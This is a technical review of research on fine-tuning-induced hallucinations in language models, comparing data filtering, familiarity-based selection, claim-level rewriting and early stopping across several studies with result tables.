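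A further experiment by Kaplan and colleagues shows that the damage depends on how the new entities are named, as well as on how many unknown facts the model learns. They taught the model to pair invented places with real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes. After 10,000 new facts, accuracy on held-out known facts had fallen by 10.3 points with the realistic names and 2.1 points with the codes. After a million, it had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and at most 4 with the codes, although the model had learned every new fact in both cases. The 8.3 in Gekhman and colleagues' equation therefore describes their particular mix of real people, places and works. A training set full of product codes might do much less harm.

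### Unknown examples concentrated in one kind of fact

Gekhman and colleagues spread the unknown examples evenly across relations, so a half-unknown set contained known examples of every relation. Real data may be less even. A company might fine-tune a model on familiar general questions and on facts about its own staff, all of them new to the model.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied this case with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people through further pre-training and left the other 1,000 unknown to the model. They set aside half of the 2,000 known people for testing.

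They then fine-tuned the model for three epochs. When all the examples of one attribute were unknown and those of the other three were known, accuracy on test questions about that attribute fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on the other attributes and on real questions from EntityQuestions.

In a second experiment, Dang and colleagues made between 5 and 100 percent of one attribute's examples unknown. When they kept the remaining known examples of that attribute, accuracy fell gradually at first and then sharply once unknown examples dominated. When they removed the known examples, accuracy fell much faster, and even a few unknown examples reduced it severely. Tests with real facts showed the same pattern. Removing known examples also shrinks the training set, so part of the extra loss may come from less practice with that kind of question. Even so, a developer should check the unknown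 share within each kind of fact, because the overall share can be low even when every example of one kind is unknown.

In Dang and colleagues' experiments, the damage was plain after three epochs, and in Kaplan and colleagues' it began after one or two. These results also answer a possible objection to the 2024 experiment, that hardly anyone fine-tunes for 50 epochs.

Early stopping helps less when none of the examples are known. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, fine-tuned two models on sets of EntityQuestions examples that were either all known or all unknown.

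| Model | Training set | Accuracy at early stop | Accuracy at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | all known | 40.3% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | all unknown | 28.3% | 24.8% |
| Mistral 7B | all known | 36.1% | 34.5% |
| Mistral 7B | all unknown | 21.2% | 18.0% |

Llama trained on the unknown set was already 12 points worse at the early stop, and further training widened the gap by less than two points. But with Gekhman and colleagues' all-unknown set, most of the damage came after the early stop. The two groups used different models and different ways of deciding what counts as known, and either difference could explain the disagreement. In both cases filtering would leave nothing to train on, so a developer with data like this needs to find known examples elsewhere.

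Much of the gap also depended on the prompt. When Gong and colleagues put solved examples with short explanations before each test question, the gap for Llama at the early stop shrank from 12 points to 1.9. They reported whichever set of examples worked best for the model trained on unknown facts, which makes the gap look smaller, but such a large drop suggests that the model still stored many of the answers it had failed to give.

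### Short answers, one task and full fine-tuning

All these comparisons of known and unknown training data rely mainly on questions with answers a few words long. Such answers are easy to grade, and each example is either known or unknown as a whole. A long answer usually mixes the two, so deleting it would throw away familiar claims along with the unfamiliar ones. Gekhman and colleagues say that filtering still needs testing on long answers. Gong and colleagues did include biographies, where the gap between known and unknown training data was much smaller, about two to three points on a factual accuracy score.

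Gekhman and colleagues also trained on question answering alone. They left out the writing, coding and summarizing examples found in a typical instruction-tuning set because these could have introduced unknown facts that the researchers couldn't count. Kaplan and colleagues did train on Alpaca, but there they compared ordinary fine-tuning with remedies other than filtering. It remains uncertain whether filtering and early stopping would perform so similarly on mixed data.

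Finally, the 2024 experiment updated every parameter of the model, whereas many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested LoRA on their mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model learned about as many of the unknown facts as with full fine-tuning, and its accuracy on the held-out known facts ended at 81 to 83 percent, compared with 78 percent after full fine-tuning. LoRA therefore reduced the loss in accuracy from about 15 points to between 10 and 12, which is still large enough for a safeguard to be useful.

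## Dropping whole examples: where to draw the line and what is lost

A developer who filters training data has to decide how well the base model must know a fact for the example to stay. With SliCK's labels, the mildest filter drops only the Unknown examples. A stricter one also drops the WeaklyKnown examples, and the strictest keeps only the HighlyKnown ones. When Gekhman and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, keeping only HighlyKnown examples gave worse results than not filtering at all.

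### Training on one category at a time

They built four training sets, each from a single category, and a fifth with the natural mix of all four. Every set had 6,142 questions, and the single-category sets also had the same number of questions from each relation. The table gives each model's accuracy on the whole test set and on the two groups of test questions that PaLM 2-S knew best before fine-tuning.

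| Training set | All questions: early stop | All questions: convergence | HighlyKnown: early stop | HighlyKnown: convergence | MaybeKnown: early stop | MaybeKnown: convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 60.1% | 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% | 69.9% | 68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% | 59.2% | 55.8% |
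| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% | 67.6% | 61.7% |

Training only on Unknown examples did the most damage. Between the early stop and convergence, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had answered correctly under every prompt, fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent. The test set has 2,464 of these questions, so the model answered about 980 fewer correctly. It also lost about 440 correct answers on MaybeKnown questions and gained only about 200 on WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions.

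WeaklyKnown examples did the same kind of damage on a smaller scale. Training on them to convergence raised accuracy on WeaklyKnown test questions from 8.6 to 17.2 percent but lowered it by 21.5 points on HighlyKnown ones. They seem less harmful in a mixture, since the filtered sets in the earlier ablation included them and still performed well at convergence.

At the early stop, the HighlyKnown-only model did well on HighlyKnown questions, as every model did, but its accuracy on MaybeKnown questions was about ten points lower than that of the model trained on MaybeKnown examples. A likely reason is that the loss is already small when the model gives the right answer every time, so training changes little. Training on a MaybeKnown example can help the model more reliably produce an answer that it has stored but sometimes misses. Kaplan and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since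 their model got worse at WeaklyKnown questions after training on HighlyKnown facts alone.

A developer doesn't have to keep only MaybeKnown examples to get this benefit. At the early stop, the natural mix scored 43.5 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the 43.6 percent for MaybeKnown examples alone, even though about a third of the mix was Unknown. Including some MaybeKnown examples was apparently enough. Which examples were dropped mattered more at convergence, where the natural mix was 1.4 points behind.

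Gekhman and colleagues also tested the models from their main experiment on seven relations that were absent from training, such as who founded a company. Fitting unknown examples was still associated with lower accuracy, but the largest drop was about 6 points, compared with 14 on the relations in the training set. A developer therefore can't ignore unknown facts about music labels just because users will mostly ask about companies.

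*Learning or Self-aligning?* (Ren, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared known and unknown training data using multiple-choice questions and fairly short training runs. Gekhman and colleagues report that its results agree with their own. The paper tested only fully known and fully unknown sets, so its results support excluding unknown facts but can't show which partly known ones to exclude.

### How much data each cut leaves

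Gekhman and colleagues could make the single-category sets the same size because they had 81,700 labeled questions to draw from. A developer with a fixed dataset has less data after every cut. Dropping only the Unknown examples from a set of 10,000 with the natural mix leaves 6,400.

Dropping examples also changes which subjects the training data cover. Three of the 12 relations concern a place's country, a place's capital and a work's country of origin, and far more of their examples counted as known for PaLM 2-S than in the other relations. The last column below gives these three relations' share of the remaining examples, calculated from the training split counts.

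| Examples kept | Share of data kept | Share of kept examples about countries and capitals |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 27% |
| All except Unknown | 64% | 38% |
| HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown | 47% | 48% |
| HighlyKnown only | 24% | 72% |
| MaybeKnown only | 23% | 26% |

Keeping only HighlyKnown facts would turn a varied dataset into one mostly about countries and capitals. It would leave 233 of the 6,721 questions about where a person was educated, or 3.5 percent. Even the mildest cut removes more than half of those questions. The single-category results don't reflect this loss because Gekhman and colleagues kept the relations balanced. In practice, a HighlyKnown-only filter could therefore give lower accuracy than the table shows.

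Losing volume may matter less than losing variety. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found that models trained on the half of the data with the best-known facts matched or beat models trained on all of it. Models trained on a random half did only slightly worse than those trained on the best-known half. Halving a set of short factual questions therefore did little harm in these tests, but a small specialist dataset may have fewer examples to spare.

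### Popular facts and obscure ones

Ghosal and colleagues sorted facts without sampling answers. In most of their experiments, they ranked questions by the subject's popularity on Wikipedia, a rough guide to how often the model had seen it in pre-training. Looking up popularity takes much less work than sampling 170 answers per question, but it gives the same ranking for every model, so it can't be used to identify what a particular model has missed.

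In their most controlled experiment, the training questions asked for a subject's country, sport or occupation, and the answer was always "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One training set asked about popular subjects, such as the car maker Chrysler, and the other about obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. The test questions had other answers, so a model could not score well by repeating the three it had trained on. Training on popular subjects gave 44.5 percent accuracy, compared with 37.4 percent for obscure ones.

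Ghosal and colleagues explain the gap with a simplified model, a transformer with one layer. It reads a question as two tokens, one for the subject and one for the type of question, and divides its attention between them. They define the salience of a fact as

S(s, r, a) = φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s),

where φ(s) and φ(a) are the vectors for the subject and the answer, r is the relation, and W_V is the matrix that stores the associations. A high value means that the subject strongly suggests the right answer. During fine-tuning, each example shifts attention toward whichever token better predicts its answer. With Chrysler, that is probably the name. With Edwin Wallock, the word "occupation" may be a better guide to "actor" than the name is, so the model learns to pay more attention to the type of question.

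The same question-type token appears in every question about occupations, so the shift affects all of them. In the simplified model, an answer becomes wrong once attention to the subject falls to d/S or below, where S is the fact's salience and d is a constant. Facts with low salience therefore fail first. Ghosal and colleagues found evidence consistent with this in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, which paid less attention to the subject after training on obscure facts. Its accuracy on the most popular test questions hardly depended on the training set, but the training set made more difference as they added less popular questions to the test.

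On this account, a model can know a fact more or less well. In simulations where pre-training included every fact, fine-tuning on the least popular facts still gave lower accuracy than fine-tuning on the most popular ones. So fine-tuning on a fact can do some harm even when the model has already learned it, as happened with the WeaklyKnown examples.

The advantage of popular facts is compatible with the poor result for HighlyKnown-only training if a filter should remove the facts the model knows worst but keep more than the ones it knows best. The popular half of a dataset is much broader than the HighlyKnown facts, which the model gets right under every prompt, and it probably includes many MaybeKnown ones.

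Ghosal and colleagues also found some benefit from filtering, even though they tuned early stopping separately for each dataset. In this test, they measured familiarity by the base model's loss. On history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the Llama model scored 61.4 percent after training on the most familiar examples, 58.8 percent after training on all of them and 55.6 percent after training on the least familiar. Early stopping made filtering nearly unnecessary for Gekhman and colleagues, but this 2.6-point gain over the full set, though small, suggests that it doesn't always do so.

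### Moving the line during training

An example's knowledge category can change as the model trains, so examples a developer drops at first may become usable later. Li, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Gradual Learning* (2024) with 169,164 short questions and two open models, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B. They first trained each model only on its MaybeKnown questions, about 22 percent of the set for Qwen2 and 25 percent for Llama 3, then classified all the questions again.

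Before the first stage, 97,841 questions were in Qwen2's two lowest categories. Afterwards, 10,439 of them had moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, although the model had not trained on any of them. Part of this was chance. When Li and colleagues classified the questions twice without training the model in between, about 5,300 moved from the lowest categories to MaybeKnown. None moved to HighlyKnown, whereas 3,618 did after training. Li and colleagues think the model inferred new facts from related ones, but it may instead have become better at recalling facts it had already stored.

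Training only on MaybeKnown questions also made Qwen2 less reliable on some questions it had known well. After the first stage, 7,144 of its 34,426 HighlyKnown questions had dropped to a lower category, compared with about 3,200 when the classification was repeated without training. In the second stage, Li and colleagues therefore included a fifth of the questions that were now HighlyKnown, along with all those that were now MaybeKnown.

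| Model | Before fine-tuning | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 29.9% | 33.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.6% | 39.2% | 39.6% |

The second stage added less than a point for either model, and further rounds on Qwen2 added nothing. Some of the gain came from recovering lost facts, as accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions rose from 85.0 to 86.9 percent. The improvement seems too small to justify classifying the data again, although keeping some HighlyKnown examples from the start would take almost no extra work. Li and colleagues compared their models with the base model rather than one trained on all the questions, so their results don't show how much the original cut helped.

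### Selecting instructions by familiarity

General instruction data are harder to filter because many examples have no single correct answer. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, developed a method called NOVA for this kind of data. The base model first writes several responses to each instruction. NOVA measures how much the responses differ, using the model's internal representations of them, and calls the result F_ins. A second model groups responses with the same meaning and finds the group that best matches the target response. The share of responses in that group is F_res. The familiarity score is

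F_familiarity = F_res / F_ins.

Familiarity is high when the model's responses agree with one another and with the target. Si and colleagues then combined the familiarity ranking with one from a separate model that scores each example's quality, and kept the top 5, 10 or 15 percent.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with responses written by GPT-4. They measured hallucination by the share of correct claims in generated biographies, and instruction following with MT-Bench, a test of open-ended requests. Nuggets, in the table below, is an earlier method for selecting examples that improve performance on other tasks, regardless of their familiarity.

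| Training data | Correct claims in biographies | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| 5% chosen by familiarity alone | 55.6% | 48.6 |
| 5% chosen by quality alone | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| 5% chosen by NOVA | 50.5% | 64.6 |
| 5% chosen by Nuggets | 47.2% | 66.2 |

Selecting examples by familiarity alone produced the most accurate biographies but lowered the MT-Bench score by 15.7 points. This drop is probably the clearest measurement of what a model can lose to filtering besides facts. Si and colleagues attribute it to ignoring other qualities of the examples, such as the complexity of the instruction and the fluency of the response. Adding the quality ranking restored the MT-Bench score but lowered accuracy by about five points.

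Familiarity doesn't account for all of NOVA's 8.6-point gain over the full dataset. Nuggets gained 5.3 points without considering familiarity, perhaps because any small selection exposes the model to fewer unknown facts. NOVA scored 3.3 to 6.8 points higher than the two selections that ignore familiarity. Keeping more of the data reduced the gain, with 48.1 percent of claims correct at 10 percent of the data and 46.9 percent at 15 percent, but hardly changed the MT-Bench score.

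Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, ran NOVA on a different set of conversations and got mixed results. The average score on three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.4 for Qwen3-4B and from 73.0 to 74.9 for Qwen3-8B. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 71.5 to 67.2, and the score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 45.8 to 36.6. Xu and colleagues were testing a competing method and used a different quality model. Their factual tests also supplied reference documents, so they are weak evidence about induced hallucinations. Still, the results are a reason to test a familiarity filter on the model being fine-tuned before relying on it.

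Meta instead generated new factual examples to match what Llama 3 had already learned. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's principle was that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Its developers took passages from the pre-training data, had Llama 3 write a question about each one and sampled its answers. Llama 3 then judged the answers against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, it generated a refusal as the training target. This method provides factual training data without deleting most of an existing set, but it requires access to the pre-training text.

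### New facts, specialist data and lost skills

By design, filtering out unknown examples prevents the model from learning new facts through fine-tuning. If a company fine-tunes a model to teach it about the company's products, filtering defeats the purpose. The company would need to supply those facts another way, such as in documents included with each question.

A base model may know so little about a specialist subject, such as a rare disease or a local tax rule, that a filter removes nearly every example on it. The evidence for this is indirect, since the uneven losses across relations in EntityQuestions involve general knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that facts in a specialist dataset are more closely connected, so training on the known ones might make more of the others usable.

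Filtering also removes examples that could teach a model to admit ignorance, and Gekhman and colleagues describe this as a possible drawback. The model can answer all the remaining questions at least occasionally, so it gets no practice in declining. The single-category experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show how much this matters.

There is better evidence that filtering can lose useful skills, since the MT-Bench results show that a filter can discard examples that teach a model to respond well. Si and colleagues point out that high-quality responses often contain expert knowledge that the base model lacks, so the most useful examples may also be the least familiar. For example, a filter could drop a detailed answer about a contract because it cites one statute absent from the model's pretraining data, even though the answer would have shown the model how to organize legal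 advice.

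## Removing single claims from long answers

Dropping whole examples is especially wasteful when answers are long. In the Open Assistant responses that Becker and colleagues tested on Qwen 3 4B, only 13 percent of the claims were unknown, but about two thirds of the responses contained at least one. Dropping those responses would leave about a third of the data. Removing only the unknown claims keeps nearly everything else, but it requires another model to rewrite the text.

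### Rewriting an answer without its unknown claims

After labeling the claims in a response, the developer has a language model rewrite the response without the unknown claims. If too little is left to answer the question, the developer uses a refusal as the training target. In Becker and colleagues' version, called Recall Rewrite, they give GPT-5 mini the full response and a list of claims to remove, and instruct it to make the smallest possible edits.

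One volunteer's answer to the tongue-twister about how much wood a woodchuck could chuck mentioned that woodchucks eat up to a pound of vegetation a day. Qwen contradicted this figure in all ten of its test answers, so GPT-5 mini replaced it with "a modest amount" throughout and left the rest of the response unchanged. Another response correctly identified a lyric as coming from "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles. Qwen named a U2 song every time, and nothing useful remained without the title, so the response became a refusal.

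The median rewritten response kept 97 percent of its characters, and the average number of claims fell from 18.5 to 16.5. Some rewrites went wrong. One edit removed the name of a song but left a question about whether the user wanted to know more about "the song." In a programming answer, GPT-5 mini replaced the code with a different construction instead of deleting a claim about it.

The refusals were less reliable. GPT-5 mini turned 302 of the 3,467 responses into refusals, and in 114 of these cases at most a quarter of the claims that depend on stored knowledge were unknown. Seven of the 114 had no unknown claims, including the answer to a simple logic puzzle about pizza. Code appeared in 31 percent of the refused responses and 14 percent of the others. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding a refusal when a response has no unknown claims. This would correct only the seven clearest mistakes,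 so a developer would probably want a stricter rule.

### Other ways to stay within the model's knowledge

UNIT also removes claims from the original response, but selects them with a probability score instead of test questions. In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) treat the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset as unknown. A language model then writes a new response from the remaining claims. Because the cut-off is relative, UNIT removes a quarter of the claims whether the model knows nearly all of them or very few. Wu and colleagues use it only on requests for information. In a chain of reasoning, a step can receive a low uncertainty score because it follows from an earlier mistake.

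A variant of this method leaves the response intact and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure about. The model learns to flag doubtful claims, but it still trains on them.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) avoid judging individual claims. For each prompt that calls for facts, they have the base model write the training response after showing it five similar prompts with human answers. They assume the model will mostly use facts from its pretraining. Other prompts, such as a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon, keep their human responses.

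The idea came from a pilot study with Llama 2 7B. Lin and colleagues had the base model write one set of biographies from memory and another using retrieved documents. It got 39 percent of its claims right from memory and 55 percent with the documents. Yet the model fine-tuned on the more accurate biographies got only 35.7 percent of its own claims right, compared with 37.9 percent for the model fine-tuned on those written from memory. The gap is small, but training on more accurate text should have helped if the accuracy of the text were all that mattered.

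FLAME trains on a base model's own answers, including their mistakes. Becker and colleagues therefore devised Evidence Rewrite, which takes a response the base model wrote, checks each claim against Wikipedia, and builds the training target from the supported claims. Removing unsupported claims shortens the response, so the base model first expands its draft to about twice the length.

### The comparison on Open Assistant

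Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B for five epochs on each version of the Open Assistant data. They asked each model about 500 varied entities from the WildHalu benchmark, roughly half of which have no Wikipedia page. They also asked for biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. An automatic checker compared every claim with web search results or Wikipedia. The false-claim counts below are calculated from the published number and share of correct claims, and rounded to the nearest hundred.

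| Training targets | WildHalu: correct / false claims | WildHalu: share correct | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: correct / false claims | Biographies: share correct | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses (standard SFT) | 8,059 / 2,500 | 76.6% | 2 | 5,061 / 9,000 | 36.0% | 4 |
| FLAME | 7,882 / 2,900 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 / 9,800 | 34.0% | 6 |
| UNIT | 8,111 / 1,900 | 81.2% | 0 | 5,043 / 6,100 | 45.1% | 3 |
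| Evidence Rewrite | 7,842 / 1,900 | 80.1% | 1 | 3,663 / 5,000 | 42.3% | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 / 1,200 | 84.2% | 55 | 2,561 / 2,000 | 56.2% | 252 |

Recall Rewrite gave the highest share of correct claims on both tests, but it also lost the most correct claims. On biographies the tradeoff looks favorable, with about 7,000 fewer false claims and 2,500 fewer correct ones. On WildHalu there were 1,300 fewer false claims but 1,900 fewer correct ones, which is worthwhile only if a false claim does about one and a half times as much harm as a correct claim does good.

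UNIT removed fewer errors but barely changed the number of correct claims. Compared with standard SFT, it avoided about 600 false claims on WildHalu and 2,900 on biographies. On WildHalu, moving from UNIT to Recall Rewrite loses nearly three correct claims for every additional false one avoided. UNIT therefore seems better for general questions, and Recall Rewrite seems better where users ask about obscure subjects and errors are serious. Becker and colleagues report one model per method, so small differences in the table may not replicate.

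More ordinary training data did not solve the problem. Standard SFT on Tülu 3, a much larger instruction set, produced biographies in which 34.4 percent of claims were correct.

Recall Rewrite also worked on a second base model, OLMo 3 7B. The share of claims that were correct rose from 77.9 to 82.7 percent on WildHalu and from 37.3 to 47.3 percent on biographies, while the number of correct claims fell by 14 percent and 30 percent, respectively. The official OLMo model, which went through reinforcement learning after SFT, did worse on WildHalu but better on biographies, where it made more correct claims and 51.8 percent of its claims were correct. It was trained on different and far more data, so this is not a controlled comparison.

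### How much of the gain comes from refusing

Studies of long answers often report FActScore, the average share of correct claims per response. Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully correct, so a model that refused every request would score 100. On biographies, Recall Rewrite raised the score from 34.1 to 76.4. Its 252 refusals account for about 50 of the 76.4 points, and in the biographies it did write, an average of only about 52 percent of claims were correct. Becker and colleagues warn against reading the higher score as better accuracy at equal coverage.

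The share of correct claims in the table excludes refusals, which favors a cautious model because the people it declines to describe are mostly those it would describe least accurately. A fairer comparison uses only the 248 people whom both models described. On average, standard SFT made 14.7 correct and 15.6 false claims about each person, and Recall Rewrite made 10.3 and 8.0. The correct share rose from about 48.5 to 56.3 percent, a gain of 8 points instead of the 20 in the table. On the 444 WildHalu entities that both models described, the gain was about 5 points.

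Most of the refusals on biographies lost little correct information. Standard SFT answered 248 of those 252 requests, and in 224 cases fewer than 40 percent of its claims were correct. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. Of these biographies, only the one of the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was at least 70 percent correct. The refusals on WildHalu lost good answers more often. In 8 of the 55 cases, standard SFT had given a mostly correct answer, including one about the blood thinner Lovenox in which all 21 claims were correct.

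When Recall Rewrite did answer, it could still make false claims. It made more of them than standard SFT did for 78 of the WildHalu entities and 22 of the people. For example, it described wings on Glaceon, a Pokémon that has none.

The number of refusals in the training data makes a large difference. Becker and colleagues repeated the training with the same rule for removing claims but with 100 refusal examples instead of 302. The model then refused 66 biographies, and 43.9 percent of its claims were correct. UNIT did slightly better, at 45.1 percent, and made about 2,000 more correct claims. A stricter rule for what counts as known raised the share to 49.8 percent. Recall Rewrite's large lead on biographies therefore seems to come mainly from its refusal examples, a form of relabelling, and less from removing single claims.

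### Changing only the share of known claims

Methods differ in wording and refusals as well as in unknown claims, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the unknown claims. Becker and colleagues therefore built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They kept every claim that needs no stored knowledge and selected randomly from the rest, so that 100, 50 or 0 percent of the selected claims were known.

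| Known share | Claims per training answer | WildHalu: correct claims | WildHalu: share correct | Biographies: correct claims | Biographies: share correct | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 5,418 | 84.7% | 2,679 | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 5,806 | 78.7% | 4,268 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4,458 | 79.0% | 3,680 | 39.1% | 4 |

Training on known claims alone gave by far the best accuracy, while the sets with 50 and 0 percent known claims gave nearly the same results as each other. If a dataset consists largely of unknown claims, removing some of them may do little for accuracy until few are left. In the original Open Assistant responses, however, most of these claims were already known, and developers would usually be working with a known share between 50 and 100 percent. Becker and colleagues did not test that range, but UNIT's gains suggest that an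 approximate filter can help there.

All three models trained on 302 refusals, but the model trained only on known claims refused to write 214 biographies, while the other two refused 13 and 4. A plausible explanation is that refusals teach a model to decline when it lacks a fact, but other examples that confidently state facts it lacks undo this training. Adding refusals to unfiltered data may therefore help much less.

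The test did not hold the length of the answers constant. Unknown claims are rarer than known ones, so Becker and colleagues had to discard many known claims to lower their share. The 50 percent model therefore saw fewer known claims in total, as well as a higher proportion of unknown ones. Shorter training answers might produce shorter, more cautious output, which would work against the result they found. But answers missing most of their known claims may also be poor examples in other ways, and the experiment covers only one base model and one dataset.

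### Where the original results disagree

FLAME did better in its original test than in the later comparison, although both used Open Assistant. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B and tested it on biographies of 183 people. FLAME raised the average share of correct claims from 44.7 to 49.5 percent. On average, each biography had 19.9 correct claims instead of 21.1, and 19.5 false ones instead of 26.8. On a second set of factual prompts, the share of correct claims barely changed, from 54.4 to 54.2 percent. On a general test of instruction following, a judge preferred the FLAME model to the standard one 51 percent of the time.

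With Qwen 3 4B, the share of correct claims fell by 2 points on biographies and 3.6 on WildHalu. Model size is the most likely reason. A 4-billion-parameter model stores fewer facts than a 70-billion-parameter model, so the answers it writes for its own training contain more mistakes. The results for Evidence Rewrite support this, since checking the self-written claims raised the correct share by 7 to 8 points over FLAME. The two studies also used different model families and selected factual prompts differently, and neither tested FLAME at several sizes. Until someone does, a developer with a small model should not train it on its own unchecked answers.

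Both studies of UNIT found that it improves accuracy, but they reached different conclusions about its drawbacks. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers in seven subject areas including finance and biomedicine. They used varying amounts of LFRQA, both alone and with a general instruction dataset. They made 32 comparisons between UNIT and unfiltered data, and UNIT improved accuracy in all of them. With all of LFRQA and no other data, UNIT raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's claims that were correct from 50 to 71 percent on biographies and from 74 to 89 percent on WildHalu. For the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, the gains were 4.9 and 2.5 percentage points.

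Llama also became less informative in every comparison, with scores falling by 5.6 to 17.5 points, while Qwen's scores rose in 11 of 16 comparisons. GPT-4o produced these scores by comparing each answer with one from a reference model and picking the more informative, ignoring whether it was true. An answer could therefore gain credit for false details and lose it when UNIT removed them. Becker and colleagues counted correct claims instead and found almost no loss. Some of the drop that Wu and colleagues measured may therefore come from removing false details, although the two studies also used different models and training data.

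Filtering still helped in Wu and colleagues' experiment, even though they trained for only three epochs. In Gekhman and colleagues' short-answer experiment, filtering added almost nothing once training stopped at the right point. But Wu and colleagues fixed the number of epochs in advance instead of using held-out data to choose a checkpoint, so they did not compare filtering with early stopping.

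### General ability and false refusals

Claim-level filtering had little effect on other tasks. Across four tests of coding, arithmetic, instruction following and common misconceptions, standard SFT averaged 69.8, Recall Rewrite 68.9 and UNIT 68.5.

On IFEval, a test with 541 precisely worded instructions, accuracy fell from 57.5 to 54.3 percent. The model trained with Recall Rewrite refused 30 of the prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing that need little or no factual knowledge. On prompts where it gave no sign of refusing, it did as well as standard SFT. The training data included a refusal to tell a funny joke, and the model apparently learned from such examples to decline creative requests. Cleaning up the mistaken refusals before training would probably recover most of this loss.

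Arithmetic accuracy fell from 83.6 percent with standard SFT to 81.3 percent with Recall Rewrite, without any refusals. Becker and colleagues attribute the drop to ordinary variation between training runs. Standard SFT solved 102 problems that Recall Rewrite missed, and missed 71 that Recall Rewrite solved. Two equally good models would produce a split this uneven only about 2 percent of the time, so it would be worth repeating the run before dismissing the difference.

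False refusals are a larger drawback. Becker and colleagues used UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones rest on a false premise, ask about an invented concept, or replace a real noun with an invented one. The rates at which the models refused answerable questions were calculated for this report from the published precision and recall.

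| Type of unanswerable question | Unanswerable refused: standard SFT | Unanswerable refused: Recall Rewrite | Answerable refused: standard SFT | Answerable refused: Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Invented noun | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite refused more of the unanswerable questions but roughly doubled the rate of false refusals. In the last group, it refused nearly half of the answerable questions. Not all of these refusals are mistakes from the user's point of view, because a question can be answerable in principle but beyond a 4-billion-parameter model. UnknownBench doesn't separate those cases from questions the base model could have answered.

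UNIT refused only 38 percent of the questions about invented concepts, fewer than standard SFT did. Removing doubtful claims made its long answers more accurate but did not reliably teach the model to decline questions it couldn't answer.

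## Stopping before the unknown examples are memorized

Rewriting long answers takes a second model and careful checking. Early stopping avoids that work, because a model usually learns the task from the known examples before it memorizes the unknown ones. The method works well when there is a long interval between learning the task and memorizing the unknown examples, and the developer can detect it. It works poorly when different tasks need different amounts of training, or when the model forgets old facts at the start of training.

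### The procedure

The developer sets aside factual questions whose subjects and answers do not appear in the training data. During training, they save checkpoints at regular intervals and measure each one's accuracy on those questions. They keep training until accuracy has clearly fallen, then go back to the most accurate checkpoint.

Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy after every epoch, which was often enough because their best checkpoints came after 5 to 10 epochs. Shorter runs need more frequent checks. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on held-out known facts rose from 82.1 percent before training to 86.9 percent after the third epoch, then dropped to 80.3 percent after the fourth. Checking only after epochs two and four would have missed the peak. In *mSFT*, Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026) checked every quarter of an epoch.

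Small differences in accuracy between checkpoints may be noise. The Alpaca test had 229 questions, so each question was worth about 0.4 points. At 87 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 2.2 points with 229 questions and 1.1 points with 1,000. Comparisons between checkpoints from the same run are somewhat more precise because the checkpoints answer the same questions, but a one-point difference is still weak evidence that one is better. If two checkpoints are nearly tied, the earlier one is probably safer because the model has had less time to memorize unknown examples.

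Logging how many known and unknown training examples the model has fitted also helps. At each check, the developer can ask the model a few hundred training questions of each kind and count how many answers it reproduces. If held-out accuracy falls while the unknown count rises, memorization is the likely cause, but if the unknown count is still near zero, the cause is something else. This log requires labeling a sample of the training data as known or unknown, though choosing the checkpoint doesn't require these labels.

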